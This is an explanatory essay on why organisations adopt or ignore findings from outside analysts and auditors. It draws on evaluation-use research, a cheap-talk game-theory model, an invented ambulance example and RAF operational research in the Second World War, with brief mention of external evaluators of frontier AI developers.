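# How organisations take up findings from external analysts and evaluators

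## What it means for an organisation to take up an outside finding

Organisations often ask outsiders to study their work. An air force might ask scientists how to search for submarines, a ministry might hire consultants to review a programme, or a legislature might send auditors into a department. The organisation then often acts on only part of what the outsiders report. People have long puzzled over this. *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* (Alkin and King, 2016) mentions a nineteenth-century scheme of school tests in Boston that ended after two years because nobody used the results. In the 1960s the US Congress made evaluation a condition of funding for many new social programmes, and a good number of the resulting reports met the legal requirement but went unused.

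Frontier AI developers are a recent case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them as companies that train or significantly extend general-purpose AI systems at a level no more than a year behind the best in existence. Outside evaluators test these systems for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and check whether the companies' safety and security claims are true.

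### From access to verification

Uptake is a change in what an organisation does or believes that follows from an outside finding. The main difficulty is establishing that the change follows from the finding, because organisations change for many reasons and outsiders sometimes recommend what insiders already wanted. Some researchers use weaker definitions. King and Pechman, whose definition appears in the handbook chapter *Intended Use of Findings*, required only "intentional and serious consideration" by someone with the potential to act. The review *Current Empirical Research on Evaluation Utilization* includes an even weaker definition, under which taking in the results counts as use, whatever the reader does or thinks afterwards.

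An invented example shows the steps between an outsider's arrival and a change in the organisation. An ambulance service hires reviewers to find out why its crews arrive late. The reviewers first need access, which means permission to see records and talk to staff, and the practical means to do so. The service gives them its call logs but withholds its personnel files. From the logs, the reviewers find that crews lose more time queuing outside hospitals than on the road. This is a finding, a statement of what is the case. They then recommend that the service pay for a nurse at the hospital door to receive patients. A recommendation is a statement of what the service should do about a finding. A manager can believe the finding and still think the nurse is a bad idea, so acceptance, the service's commitment to act, is a separate step. The next step is implementation, when the service does what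 it committed to do. The final step is verification, when someone other than the people responsible checks that it was done.

The team makes 20 recommendations. Managers accept 16 and refuse 4. A year later the service reports that it has carried out 11 of the 16. An inspector visits and can confirm only 8 of those, because the other 3 exist as memos that no crew has read. Managers had budgeted for 2 of the 8 before the reviewers arrived.

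| What someone counts | Number | "Uptake rate" |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Settled either way (reported done, or refused) | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| Reported done, as a share of those accepted | 11 of 16 | 69% |
| Reported done, as a share of all | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Confirmed by the inspector | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Confirmed, and not already planned | 6 of 20 | 30% |

The rate runs from 80% down to 30%, even though nobody has lied. Only the bottom row matches the definition of uptake given above, and it also takes the most work to fill in.

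The row for "settled either way" may look contrived, but American law has something close to it. In the chapter on inspectors general, the auditors who work inside US federal agencies, the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* separates a "management decision", in which an agency's managers evaluate an audit report and settle their response, from "final action", the completion of whatever they decided was necessary. If they decide that nothing is necessary, the decision itself counts as final action. An agency can therefore reach final action on a report by declining to do anything about it. (The rule applies to whole audit reports, so the table stretches it a little by applying it to single recommendations.)

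The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, separates recommendations that were refused from those that were completed. In reviewing seven years of recommendations to the Department of Defense, GAO (2008) classifies each one as open, closed and implemented, or closed and not implemented. Its staff may interview officials, obtain documents or search agency databases before they record a recommendation as implemented, and a senior executive then reviews the entry. GAO counts an action that meets the spirit of a recommendation rather than its letter as implementation, but it leaves a recommendation open if the agency has acted on only one part. By October 2008 the department had implemented 80% of the recommendations from 2001 and 12% of those from 2007, so comparing two bodies' implementation rates means little unless their recommendations are about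 equally old.

Counts have two other faults, whichever row is used. They give the recommendation for a nurse at the hospital door the same weight as one for a new mileage form, so an organisation could refuse the one change that would save lives and still score 95%. They also leave out findings that the analysts could not make. The service withheld its personnel files, so the team never learned whether tired crews drive more slowly, and the missing finding does not lower the service's rate.

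Many findings can be lost before any recommendation is made. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) asked 1,229 social scientists at Canadian universities what had become of their research over the previous five years, using a six-step ladder in which each step builds on the one below. 868 had passed results to practitioners, 800 thought that practitioners had read and understood them, 630 had seen their work cited in practitioners' reports, 534 knew of efforts to adopt it, 460 believed that it had influenced a decision, and 412 reported an application. The largest loss was at the first step, where 361 had rarely or never sent their results to anyone who might use them. These are the researchers' own accounts, and an answer of "sometimes" was enough to pass a step. The 33% who reached the top were therefore reporting that their work was at least sometimes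 applied, which is a much weaker result than a third of all studies being applied.

### Use in decisions, in thinking and for show

The ladder and the table both measure action, which fits only one of the three kinds of use that evaluation researchers have distinguished since the 1970s. That kind is instrumental use, in which a finding directly changes a decision, as when the service reads the review and pays for the nurse. In conceptual use, a finding changes how people think about a problem without immediately deciding anything. Suppose the managers refuse to pay for the nurse but stop thinking of lateness as a driving problem. An inspector who returned after one year would record a refusal, but three years after the review the managers design a new station differently because of it.

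Symbolic use means using a finding, or the fact of having commissioned it, to justify a decision already made. Alkin and King credit sociologist Karin Knorr with describing two forms of it in 1977. In one, an official announces an evaluation to signal that something is being done while the needed action is postponed. In the other, which she described as more common, the official has already decided on other grounds and publicly cites the data in support.

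These categories overlap. Donald Pelz, quoted by Alkin and King, imagined a decision-maker who has already chosen an option when the evidence arrives. If the evidence strengthens his own belief in the choice, the use is conceptual. If he takes the same evidence to a legislative committee to defend the choice, the use is symbolic. The report and the decision are the same in both cases, so an observer needs to know what the decision-maker believed and when. Other schemes have more categories, and Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, distinguished seven.

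Beliefs and motives are hard to see, so a researcher working from public records usually has to rely on documented responses, which are specific actions that the organisation has publicly attributed to an outside finding. Counting these responses is useful, but the count leaves out managers who changed their minds without saying so, and it includes changes that the organisation credits to its reviewers but was going to make anyway.

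Uptake is not good in itself, because outside advice can be wrong. The reviewers may have misread the call logs, or putting the nurse at the door may lead to more deaths elsewhere than it prevents there. Patton, in *Misuse*, quotes Marvin Alkin's remark that "nonuse of a poorly done evaluation is highly laudatory", and both of them treat how much an organisation uses an evaluation as separate from whether it uses it properly. Advice can also become outdated. GAO's category of closed and not implemented includes both recommendations that changed circumstances have made pointless and those that the department never meant to follow. An uptake rate of 100% would be a little worrying. It would mean that the advisers were never wrong, that they recommended only what they expected the organisation to accept, or that nobody inside was checking their advice.

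### Who the outsiders are

An organisation's ability to head off an unwelcome finding depends a good deal on who pays the outsider, who grants access and who may publish.

An analyst on the staff of a commander or manager is paid by the organisation, sees only what the boss allows, and publishes only with permission. Operational research (operations research in American usage) uses scientific and statistical methods to study an organisation's operations and advise those who run them. In wartime it was often done by staff analysts of this kind, civilian scientists who advised a military headquarters from within. Such analysts are outsiders by training but work inside the chain of command, and they can lose an argument without anyone outside the organisation knowing it took place.

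A contracted reviewer comes from another firm or institute, but the client pays, and the contract sets what the reviewer may see and who owns the report. Some of these reviewers help with the client's work more than they judge it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls it "supplementation" when outside specialists add expertise or capacity to a developer's own testing rather than primarily examining its claims.

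In most of the AI cases, "external evaluator" means a person or body outside the organisation's chain of command who assesses its work or products. The more independent ones are funded elsewhere, choose their own methods and expect to publish, but they usually still depend on the organisation for access. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers who let assessors see non-public information typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Independent funding is therefore not enough, because an evaluator without access can assess very little. One proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, someone external who works inside the organisation with access close to an employee's.

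Official auditors have the strongest position, because they are publicly funded and the law supports their access. Either house of Congress can order GAO to evaluate a programme, a committee can request an evaluation, and the head of GAO can start one without being asked. GAO also has broad rights to agency information. Its primary client is Congress, not the agency under audit (GAO 2018). An inspector general must post a recommendation online within three days of sending the final version to the head of the agency, unless the law forbids disclosure. Even so, managers decide whether to accept these auditors' recommendations, and the "management decision" in the U.S. Code can be a refusal.

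### Why a sound finding might go nowhere

An organisation may fail to act even when a finding is right and the recommendation is sensible. Three possible causes concern its relation to the outsider: unclear demand, distrust and disputed scope. Other possible causes are cost, lack of capacity and conflict with the organisation's interests. As a rough test, causes in this second group would block the same recommendation even if an insider had made it.

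Unclear demand means that no one with power to act has asked the question that the finding answers. Cronbach and Suppes, cited by Alkin and King, distinguished studies in which a decision-maker wants particular information from studies that follow the investigator's own commitments and hunches. If unclear demand is the problem, commissioned studies should change more decisions than equally good studies that began with a researcher's curiosity. Findings that go unused should also go undisputed, because there is no meeting at which they would come up. A finding that a senior manager specifically requested, received on time and then ignored would be evidence against this explanation.

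Distrust means that one side doubts the other's competence, motives or discretion. The ambulance service may fear a leak to the newspapers, while the reviewers may suspect that someone has tidied the logs. A strong sign of distrust is that the same finding gets a different reception depending on who delivers it or how long the two sides have worked together. Economists have formal models of distrust about motives, in which an adviser with different aims finds it hard to be believed. Heavy demands for re-analysis and narrow access are weaker signs, because an organisation can have ordinary security reasons for both.

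Demand is hard to separate from trust. In the Canadian survey, the most consistent predictor of progress up the ladder was what Landry and colleagues called users' context, which helped to explain five of the six steps. A researcher's stated focus on users' needs explained none. The index of users' context combines researchers' impressions of how pertinent, credible and timely users found their work. Pertinence is close to demand and credibility is close to trust, so the result shows that receptive users matter but not what made them receptive.

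Disputed scope is disagreement over which questions the outsider is entitled to study or advise on. Whether the finding is true may hardly matter. The ambulance managers, for example, accept everything about routes and rotas but strike out two recommendations on pay, commenting that they had asked about lateness. It would be evidence of disputed scope if an organisation accepted findings on some subjects and rejected them on others, when the cost and the quality of evidence were about equal. It would also be evidence if the same advice succeeded once it came from someone whose right to give it was beyond question.

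When cost is the obstacle, it should show up late in the process. Managers accept the recommendations and carry out the cheaper ones first, but the expensive ones wait until there is new money. Lack of capacity looks similar, except that the organisation has the money but too few staff, so its own projects would probably slip as well. External evaluators can also lack capacity. The Frontier Model Forum says that few bodies can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and that re-running a developer's tests thoroughly takes substantial time and computing. Such shortages reduce the number of findings available for organisations to take up.

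Conflict with interests may explain a refusal when the organisation understood the advice but disliked its likely effect on revenue, reputation or somebody's career. One sign is that it refuses cheap recommendations that would harm these interests while accepting expensive ones that would not. Another is that it changes its mind when publicity or a new law changes the consequences of refusing. AI developers are an obvious place to look for this conflict because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, they pursue speed and market position while also judging whether their own systems are too risky to release.

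The reasons organisations give for their response to a finding are weak evidence of their actual reasons. A manager who fears for his budget can say that the reviewers exceeded their remit, and one who thinks the reviewers incompetent may find it more polite to plead a shortage of staff. It is more informative to compare responses to the same advice from two messengers, or to two pieces of advice that cost the same but threaten different people. Such comparisons are much harder to find, and most historical cases involve only one organisation, one adviser and whatever the two of them wrote down.

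## Theories of why advice is adopted or ignored

A single case of ignored advice usually fits several explanations, so an observer needs to know beforehand what each one predicts. The main theories come from management science, policy studies and economics. They describe quite different advisers, from a company's own scientist to an academic whom no official had met, and some of their disagreements come from this difference.

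### Who has to understand whom

*The Researcher and The Manager* (Churchman and Schainblatt, 1965) reviewed opinions about implementation, which it defined as how a manager may come to use the results of scientific work. (This is broader than the step called implementation in the ambulance example.) The opinions differ on whether the manager has to understand the researcher and whether the researcher has to understand the manager.

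| | Manager need not understand researcher | Manager must understand researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher need not understand manager | Separate functions | Communication |
| Researcher must understand manager | Persuasion | Mutual understanding |

Vollmer (1965), one of several replies titled *Commentary* in *Management Science*, describes the separate-functions view as one in which managers are free to accept or reject a design and neither side interferes in the other's job. The ambulance reviewers would design a workable remedy, such as a nurse at the hospital door, hand it over, and take no further part. On the communication view, the managers need to understand the analysis well enough to see why the call logs lead to that remedy. On the persuasion view, the reviewers study the managers. If they learn that the director dreads another quarrel with the hospital, for example, they present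 the nurse as a way to avoid one.

Churchman and Schainblatt favoured mutual understanding, partly because they thought one-sided understanding could do harm. Managers who study their scientists may bend the science towards the company's objectives, as Vollmer explains, while scientists who set out to overcome managers' resistance may persuade them to accept something that defeats those objectives. Bennis (1965), in his *Commentary*, identifies the main obstacles as "politics" and the "unconscious", both of which are common among researchers and managers alike. Each group should therefore examine its own resistances before the other's.

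Bennis admired the paper but doubted this remedy. He thought people find it hard enough to take criticism from someone they trust, let alone to criticise themselves. He had also seen researchers and managers collaborate well without mutual understanding, and suspected that trust and open communication were enough. He added that mutual understanding matters more when a problem involves human values, and that expertise alone might be persuasive when it does not. On that view, the ambulance reviewers' reputation might be enough to get a new route map adopted, but probably not a new rota.

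In another *Commentary*, written from a London consultancy, Beer (1965) supported mutual understanding for a more practical reason. He argued that a manager will tell a visiting academic that he wants to maximise profit, but someone who works with him discovers that he cares more about robust policies and smooth running, and that his public goals are mixed up with private ones. Beer also thought that British managers distrusted analysts who published, because publication exposed the manager's inadequacies and promoted the analyst. He doubted that even 5% of British operational research had been published over twenty years of civil applications.

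All of this rests only on the testimony of experienced people. Later surveys asked managers and researchers what they thought of such propositions, but their preferences among the four positions do not show which one gets advice adopted. The theory also fits some outsiders better than others. Beer took it as an ethical premise that the researcher serves the manager, and that anyone who criticises the manager is acting in some other role. Auditors act in that other role. Vollmer hoped that researchers and managers could achieve "adaptation without assimilation", and assimilation is a serious danger for auditors because an auditor who understands the managers very well may start making excuses for them.

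### Two communities, and ideas that seep in

Many researchers never work alongside the people who might use their findings. Nathan Caplan, an American social scientist, proposed in 1979 that researchers and policy makers belong to "two communities", each with its own values, language and time scale. *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?* traces the idea to C. P. Snow's description of the humanities and the natural sciences as two cultures. An academic might spend three years establishing whether tired crews drive more slowly, then write up the answer, with caveats, for other academics, while the official has to settle next year's rota by March. Both are being reasonable, and on Caplan's account more research of the same kind will not help much, though people who can work in both communities might.

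The account does not easily explain differences within a community. Two officials in the same ministry work to the same calendar and use the same jargon, yet one may read research constantly while the other never does.

Weiss doubted that direct use was the right thing to look for. Her seven meanings of research use include a problem-solving model, in which research supplies the missing information for a decision, and Weiss spelled out what this would take. Someone must face a well-defined decision and have the authority to make it. The issue must turn at least partly on information, and someone must have worked out which information is missing. The research must fit the circumstances, give a clear and well-supported answer, and arrive while the decision-makers are still wrestling with the issue. They must also understand it, and it must not run against strong political interests. That is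 roughly eight conditions. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would hold about 17% of the time. (The 80% is invented, but it shows how a system full of competent people could still produce very little direct use.)

Her alternative is the "enlightenment" model, in which most social research has its effect through conceptual use. Concepts and generalisations from research gradually spread among informed people and change how they think about a problem, usually without anyone being able to name the study responsible. The researcher need not share the officials' goals.

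Weiss (1980), in *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion*, supported the idea with interviews that she, Michael Bucuvalas and Laurie Bauman had conducted with 155 senior people in American mental health agencies. Of these, 57% said they consciously used social science research and gave some illustration, but only 7% could describe a fairly concrete application. Many were also uncomfortable with the suggestion that they made decisions. They drafted, advised, conferred and testified, and policy took shape through small steps in many offices until someone perhaps ratified it. Weiss called this process decision accretion. It suggests a deeper form of unclear demand, because officials who do not believe they are making decisions are unlikely to ask for findings to inform them.

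The evidence that research shaped these officials' thinking comes mostly from the officials themselves. Weiss was suspicious of such favourable answers, but their detail persuaded her that the officials were describing something real. A harder problem is that enlightenment is difficult to refute, since someone can trace almost any change of policy to an earlier idea. Weiss also warned that enlightenment spreads invalid generalisations along with good ones, and that sensational research can crowd out important work.

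Weiss and Bucuvalas also used the interviews to explain how officials judge a study. In a truth test, officials ask whether the study is reliable, based on the soundness of its methods and its agreement with what they already believe. In a utility test, they ask whether it gives any direction, either by pointing to a feasible action or by challenging current practice in a way that opens up alternatives. Within each test, strength on one consideration can make up for weakness on the other. Ambulance managers who already suspected the hospital queues might accept rather thin data about them, while managers who blamed the drivers would scrutinise the methods. The account also implies that officials will sometimes value a study because it criticises what they are doing.

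### Advice from someone with a stake

An official who applies a truth test to a study may also need to judge whether its author can be trusted. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender and a receiver who want somewhat different things. The receiver acts on the sender's message, and the action affects both. Messages have no direct effect on either party's payoff, and the receiver cannot check them.

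In the simplest version, the right amount to spend on hospital-door nurses is some fraction *x* of £1 million, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Only the reviewers know *x*. The managers want to spend exactly *x*, and their loss is the square of the error. The reviewers want them to spend *x* + *b*, and their loss is the square of the distance from that. Both groups know the bias, *b*.

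Exact honesty breaks down whenever *b* is above zero. If *b* is 1/20, the reviewers want a figure £50,000 above the right one. If the managers believed every figure, reviewers who knew that £400,000 was right would say £450,000. The managers would learn to subtract £50,000, the reviewers would then add £100,000, and precise figures would soon carry no information. Vague messages can still be informative. Crawford and Sobel showed that, in equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the range of possible values into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true one.

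The number of intervals follows from a short calculation. Managers who learn only the interval spend its midpoint, which is their best guess. Take a boundary at *a*, with an interval of length *l* below it and one of length *m* above. Reviewers who know that the truth is exactly *a* must be indifferent between the two messages, or reviewers close to the boundary would misreport. Their ideal, *a* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the midpoints *a* − *l*/2 and *a* + *m*/2, which gives *m* = *l* + 4*b*. Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* intervals and the shortest has length *L*, their lengths must add up to 1:

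*NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

Since *L* has to be positive, *N* distinct messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With *b* = 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the reviewers can convey at most three.

| Message | Right amount lies between | Managers spend |
|---|---|---|
| Low | £0 and £133,000 | £67,000 |
| Medium | £133,000 and £467,000 | £300,000 |
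| High | £467,000 and £1 million | £733,000 |

Reviewers who know that £400,000 is the right amount would prefer £450,000. Saying "medium" gets them £300,000, and saying "high" gets them £733,000. They truthfully say "medium" because £300,000 is closer to what they want. The messages are least precise for the largest amounts, where the managers have most reason to suspect exaggeration.

With *b* = 1/4, the left-hand side is 1 for two messages, which is too large. The reviewers now want £250,000 too much. Wherever the managers draw a line between "low" and "high", reviewers who know the right amount is just below it would rather say "high", so the word no longer carries information. The managers do best to ignore the report and spend £500,000, even though the reviewers know the right answer.

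Both sides lose by this. If the reviewers with *b* = 1/4 could commit to reporting *x* exactly, their average loss would fall from about 0.15 to 0.06, and the managers' from 0.08 to zero. But once the reviewers know *x*, they have a reason to distort it, and the managers know this, so it is rational for the managers to disbelieve them. It is also rational for the reviewers to be guarded, because precise honesty would get them less than they want from a trusting manager and nothing extra from a sceptical one. The same reasoning applies when the ambulance service briefs its reviewers. The service is then the better-informed party, and if it would like a mild report, the reviewers should discount what it tells them.

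Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, communication can be more informative when preferences are closer, provided that the two sides settle on the most informative equilibrium. Even two parties with nearly identical aims may fail to do so, because there is always an equilibrium in which the managers ignore everything and the reviewers therefore have no reason to say anything useful. The assumption that messages cannot be checked is also very restrictive. Real reviewers can produce the call logs, and they lose future work if they become known for lying. Navin Kartik showed in 2009 that costs of lying can support more informative messages.

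### Who pays for the change

Aims may conflict within the organisation itself. In *The Self-Evaluating Organization* (1972), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky imagined an organisation that continually checked whether its programmes were working and changed them when they were not. He came to think that evaluation and organisation were partly at odds, because evaluation encourages change and scepticism while an organisation needs stability and commitment. Change also leaves some people worse off, and they can usually work this out early.

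Suppose a report finds that ambulances lose time at the hospital door rather than on the road. The head of driver training could lose part of her budget, some of her standing, and perhaps her responsibility for reducing delays. She may therefore oppose the report even if she believes its findings, while a colleague who would manage the nurses may strongly support it.

Almost any recommendation leaves someone worse off, so an observer can always find a threatened interest to explain a refusal afterwards. The theory can be tested only if the observer names the likely losers before the organisation responds. It also has to explain why organisations sometimes do close programmes, presumably because someone who gains from the change, or someone above the losers, has the power to push it through.

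The theories differ most usefully in the remedies they imply. Closer contact should help if the obstacle is poor understanding or a difference of language, but it will not make the head of driver training more willing to lose her budget. Releasing the underlying data should help managers who doubt an adviser's motives, because they can then check the claim. But if Beer was right about publication, releasing the data to the public could make the same managers less willing to cooperate next time.

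| Theory | Who adopts advice | What they adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual understanding | Managers who work closely with the analyst | Advice that fits their real aims |
| Two communities | Officials at home in both worlds | Timely findings in plain official language |
| Enlightenment | Many people, over years, often unknowingly | Broad ideas, seldom a specific recommendation |
| Truth and usefulness tests | Officials who find a study both credible and helpful | Expected findings on modest evidence, surprising ones on strong evidence |
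| Strategic advice | Listeners whose aims are close to the adviser's, or who can check the claims | Rough guidance if the bias is small, and nothing uncheckable if it is large |
| Organisational self-protection | Units that gain, or superiors who can overrule the losers | Changes that spare the budgets, status and territory of those who must agree |

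## Operational research in the Second World War

Between 1939 and 1941 the Royal Air Force (RAF) attached small groups of scientists to the headquarters of its commands. Fighter Command defended Britain, Bomber Command attacked Germany, and Coastal Command protected shipping from German submarines, or U-boats. These staff analysts had some of their advice accepted and some rejected, often by the same officers, which makes it easier to see what the accepted advice had in common.

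The physicist Patrick Blackett became scientific adviser to the head of Coastal Command in March 1941 and moved in January 1942 to the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy. E. J. Williams, also a physicist, succeeded him at Coastal Command and followed him to the Admiralty about a year later. Coastal Command's research section never had more than about 25 people, according to the Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963).

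### Depth charges, convoys and mechanics

Aircraft attacked U-boats with depth charges, bombs that explode underwater after a set delay or at a set depth. Early in the war, they were usually set to explode at 100 to 150 feet. Williams studied the attacks up to August 1941 and found that about 1% had definitely sunk the U-boat and another 2.5% had probably done so.

Walton, an independent scholar who has studied the section's methods, explains that the deep setting was based on the assumption that a U-boat would have dived by the time the charges fell. But in about 40% of attacks the U-boat was still visible, or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. The crew knew where these boats were, but a charge exploding 100 feet down could do little to them because it killed only within 15 or 20 feet. Boats that had dived earlier were at a more suitable depth, but the crew no longer knew where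 they were. Williams estimated that a visible or just-submerged boat was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been under for longer. If that ratio held for each boat, the 40% of attacks that crews were wasting accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the possible kills.

Adoption was slow, although nobody seems to have opposed the idea very strongly. The main points had already appeared in a paper of December 1939, and Coastal Command's own staff knew that surfaced boats mattered most. The difficulty was partly mechanical, because no trigger could set off the charge at less than 100 feet. One that worked at 25 feet arrived in July 1942, nearly a year after the last attack Williams had analysed. Walton gives more weight to the long process of convincing the air staff with evidence.

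The section also wanted a stronger explosive. The volume in which a charge is lethal grows with the cube of the lethal radius, so a 20% larger radius would raise the chance of a kill by about 73%. But the Admiralty, which allocated explosives, put torpedoes first. Coastal Command got the stronger explosive in April 1942.

The proportion of attacks on visible U-boats that sank them rose from 2% or 3% in 1941 to about 40% in 1944. Over the same period, besides changing the depth setting, crews began using the new explosive, aimed better and spaced their charges more widely. The section claimed only part of the credit for the rise, although popular accounts sometimes attribute most of it to the depth setting.

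Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys, groups under naval escort, and the Navy had believed that smaller convoys were safer. In *Studies of War* (1962), Blackett recalled that his group of Admiralty scientists came to doubt this while studying how to divide shipbuilding between merchant ships and escorts. Convoys averaging 32 ships had lost 2.5% of them, and convoys averaging 54 ships had lost 1.1%. That comes to 0.8 ships per small convoy and 0.6 per large one, so the number of sinkings per convoy had hardly depended on its size.

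The group then looked for a reason, since large convoys might just have been luckier. A U-boat is about as likely to find a large convoy as a small one. Its chance of getting past the escorts depends on how thinly they are spread around the convoy's edge. Doubling the number of ships doubles the convoy's area but lengthens its edge by only about 40%. Once inside, the U-boat has more targets than it can attack, so extra ships add little to the losses. Sailing in larger convoys also means there are fewer of them, so each can have more escorts.

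Blackett recalled deciding that he would send his own family across the Atlantic in a large convoy. The Admiralty began to enlarge convoys in the spring of 1943, after some weeks of argument. The U-boats withdrew from the North Atlantic that May for several reasons, so it is hard to tell how many ships the larger convoys saved. The change needed very little new equipment and did not obviously harm anyone's budget or standing.

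In the third case, Coastal Command had asked directly how to reduce maintenance, because it was short of aircraft and wanted those it had to fly more. Cecil Gordon, a biologist, supervised the work, which Williams had started in 1942. In its report that November, the section argued that the right proportion of aircraft to keep ready to fly was not necessarily a high one. A squadron can keep nearly all its aircraft ready by rarely flying them, but its mechanics will then have little to do.

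The section tested this on a squadron of Whitley bombers. It added one flight per day of suitable weather until there was always one aircraft waiting for a mechanic, which showed that the mechanics were fully employed. An observer recorded the state of every aircraft each half-hour. In three of the trial's five months, the squadron beat its previous record for flying per aircraft by 61%, with few changes to the maintenance organisation. The squadron may also have tried harder because it was being observed, and the trial had no comparison squadron. Coastal Command then had the section help design a system for all its squadrons.

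By early 1944 Gordon was advising the Air Ministry, which was extending the method to other commands. In Transport Command, technical officers liked the reports of a similar section, but some senior officers feared that it was exceeding its advisory role. Their objection seems to have been to the section's scope, and it came after the method had proved itself elsewhere.

Commanders adopted some findings only in part. The section found that radar operators' performance peaked after a quarter of an hour and stayed low after about 40 minutes, and psychologists at Cambridge independently agreed that no watch should exceed half an hour. Coastal Command accepted the evidence and began changing operators every 45 minutes. This was an improvement, since the average watch had previously lasted well over an hour, but the recommendation would still count as unmet on a checklist.

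Better records could settle a disagreement. In late 1942 the air staff wanted a bigger bomb for use against U-boats, while the section preferred a larger number of small ones. Crews claimed to drop their charges within 20 yards of the target along the line of flight, and the staff thought this reasonable. Photographs showed that errors were typically 50 to 60 yards, and that crews aimed about 60 yards too far ahead because their instructions overcorrected for the U-boat's movement. The section recommended widening the gap between charges from 36 feet to 100, and Coastal Command agreed in March 1943. The section expected the change to raise the kill rate from 19% of attacks to 26%. Both sides could check the claims for themselves, unlike the listener in Crawford and Sobel's model.

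### One unwelcome finding and one welcome estimate

The best-known unwelcome finding of the war came from outside the research sections. In 1941 Bomber Command's crews were reporting successful night attacks on German factories and railways. Lord Cherwell, the physicist who advised Prime Minister Winston Churchill, had a civil servant, David Bensusan-Butt, examine more than 600 photographs taken from bombers in June and July. Butt reported in August that about one in three of the aircraft recorded as having attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial area, the figure was about one in ten.

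Some senior air officers questioned whether the photographs Butt had analysed were a fair sample. That objection might have stopped a report by a junior analyst at their own headquarters, but Cherwell passed Butt's report to Churchill, who sent it to the head of the RAF and asked for urgent attention. Bomber Command gained its own research section in September, and new navigational aids became a priority. Some of these aids were already in development, so the report probably did more to speed up the search for accuracy than to start it.

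The RAF could respond to the finding by improving crews' navigation, giving them targets larger than factories, or using some of the aircraft elsewhere. It worked on navigation, and a directive of February 1942 also ordered attacks on whole industrial cities. On the night of 28 March, 234 aircraft attacked Lübeck, an old port that Canada's official history of its air force describes as fairly easy to find, poorly defended and very likely to burn.

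Two days later Cherwell sent Churchill a short paper on what such bombing might achieve. He reckoned that an average bomber would survive for about 14 operations and carry three tons each time, so it would drop about 40 tons in its life. Experience of German raids on Britain suggested that each ton on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. One bomber would therefore make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. Cherwell expected factories to deliver about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If only half their bombs hit the 58 largest German towns, which had about 22 million inhabitants, they would be enough to make 20 to 40 million people homeless.

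Henry Tizard, a chemist who had led the scientific planning of Britain's air defences before the war, thought the estimate five times too high, and Blackett thought it six times too high. The multiplication was correct, but they disputed the inputs. Tizard doubted that so many bombers would arrive or that so many bombs would fall on towns. Blackett pointed out that bombers delivered towards the end of the period would not complete their 14 operations before it ended. After the war, Blackett said the estimate had been about ten times too high.

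Their criticism did not change the policy. C. P. Snow's *Science and Government* (1961) presents the episode as one scientist defeating two better ones through his access to the Prime Minister. That access clearly mattered, but the directive on cities was already six weeks old when Cherwell wrote his paper, and the RAF had bombed Lübeck. His paper therefore looks at least partly like symbolic use. The episode also weakens any simple lesson from the Butt Report, because Cherwell secured a hearing for that report's sound finding and, the following year, for his own poor estimate.

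### Slide-rule strategy

Tizard and Blackett also cared about bombing estimates because every long-range bomber sent to Germany was unavailable for the Atlantic. *Closing the Mid-Atlantic Air Gap* describes a dispute between the Admiralty and Coastal Command on one side and Bomber Command, the Air Ministry and Churchill on the other.

According to MacKay (2023) in *Slide-Rule Strategy*, Blackett asked what a single aircraft could achieve. Coastal Command's section calculated this from the battles of 1942 and 1943. On 43 days when U-boats threatened convoys that had no air cover, they sank 75 ships. On 38 days with air cover, against groups of about the same size, they sank 24. At the first rate the covered convoys would have lost about 66 ships, so the aircraft had saved roughly 42, though the section's own figure was 43. The section assumed that an aircraft lasted 40 flights, added an allowance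 for the U-boats that aircraft sank, and concluded that each aircraft saved 16 ships in its lifetime. The days without cover may have differed in other ways, such as distance from land or weather, but the estimate would have to be very wrong for the aircraft to look wasted.

A more ambitious argument concerned the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats crossed on their way to and from bases in France. Williams had worked out a way to predict how many of them patrols would see:

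sightings = hours flown × speed × effective width searched × surfaced U-boats per square mile

Suppose aircraft fly 1,000 hours at 120 miles per hour and effectively search a strip five miles wide. They cover 600,000 square miles, so with one surfaced U-boat per 20,000 square miles they should make 30 sightings. In March 1943 the Admiralty used Williams's work to ask for 190 more long-range bombers for the Bay.

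Air Marshal John Slessor, the new head of Coastal Command, would have received these bombers, but he attacked the plan. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, he called it "slide-rule strategy of the worst kind". He argued that nobody could forecast a battle "by doing sums", because leadership, morale, courage and skill mattered most. The head of the RAF also objected to moving bombers on the basis of a theoretical calculation, and Churchill refused to take them from the bombing of Germany or the protection of convoys.

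The RAF's resistance to losing bombers fits the theory of organisational self-protection reasonably well, but Slessor's resistance to the plan does not, because it would have enlarged his own command. He wanted convoys to have priority, a reasonable disagreement about strategy. He also complained that he had received the paper only the day before the meeting, and that the Admiralty had not first discussed it with "the man most directly concerned, namely myself". He worked closely with his own research section at the time, so he seems to have objected to analysts from another service telling him, without warning, how to fight his campaign.

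Within weeks Slessor had changed his mind, perhaps at someone else's urging, and he drafted a telegram asking Washington for 72 aircraft for the Bay. The Americans replied that there were no spare aircraft, and hardly any reinforcements came before October, so Coastal Command fought the summer's campaign mostly with the aircraft it already had. From May to early August, aircraft sank 28 U-boats and damaged 22 in the area, including some attacked by aircraft from Gibraltar and North Africa.

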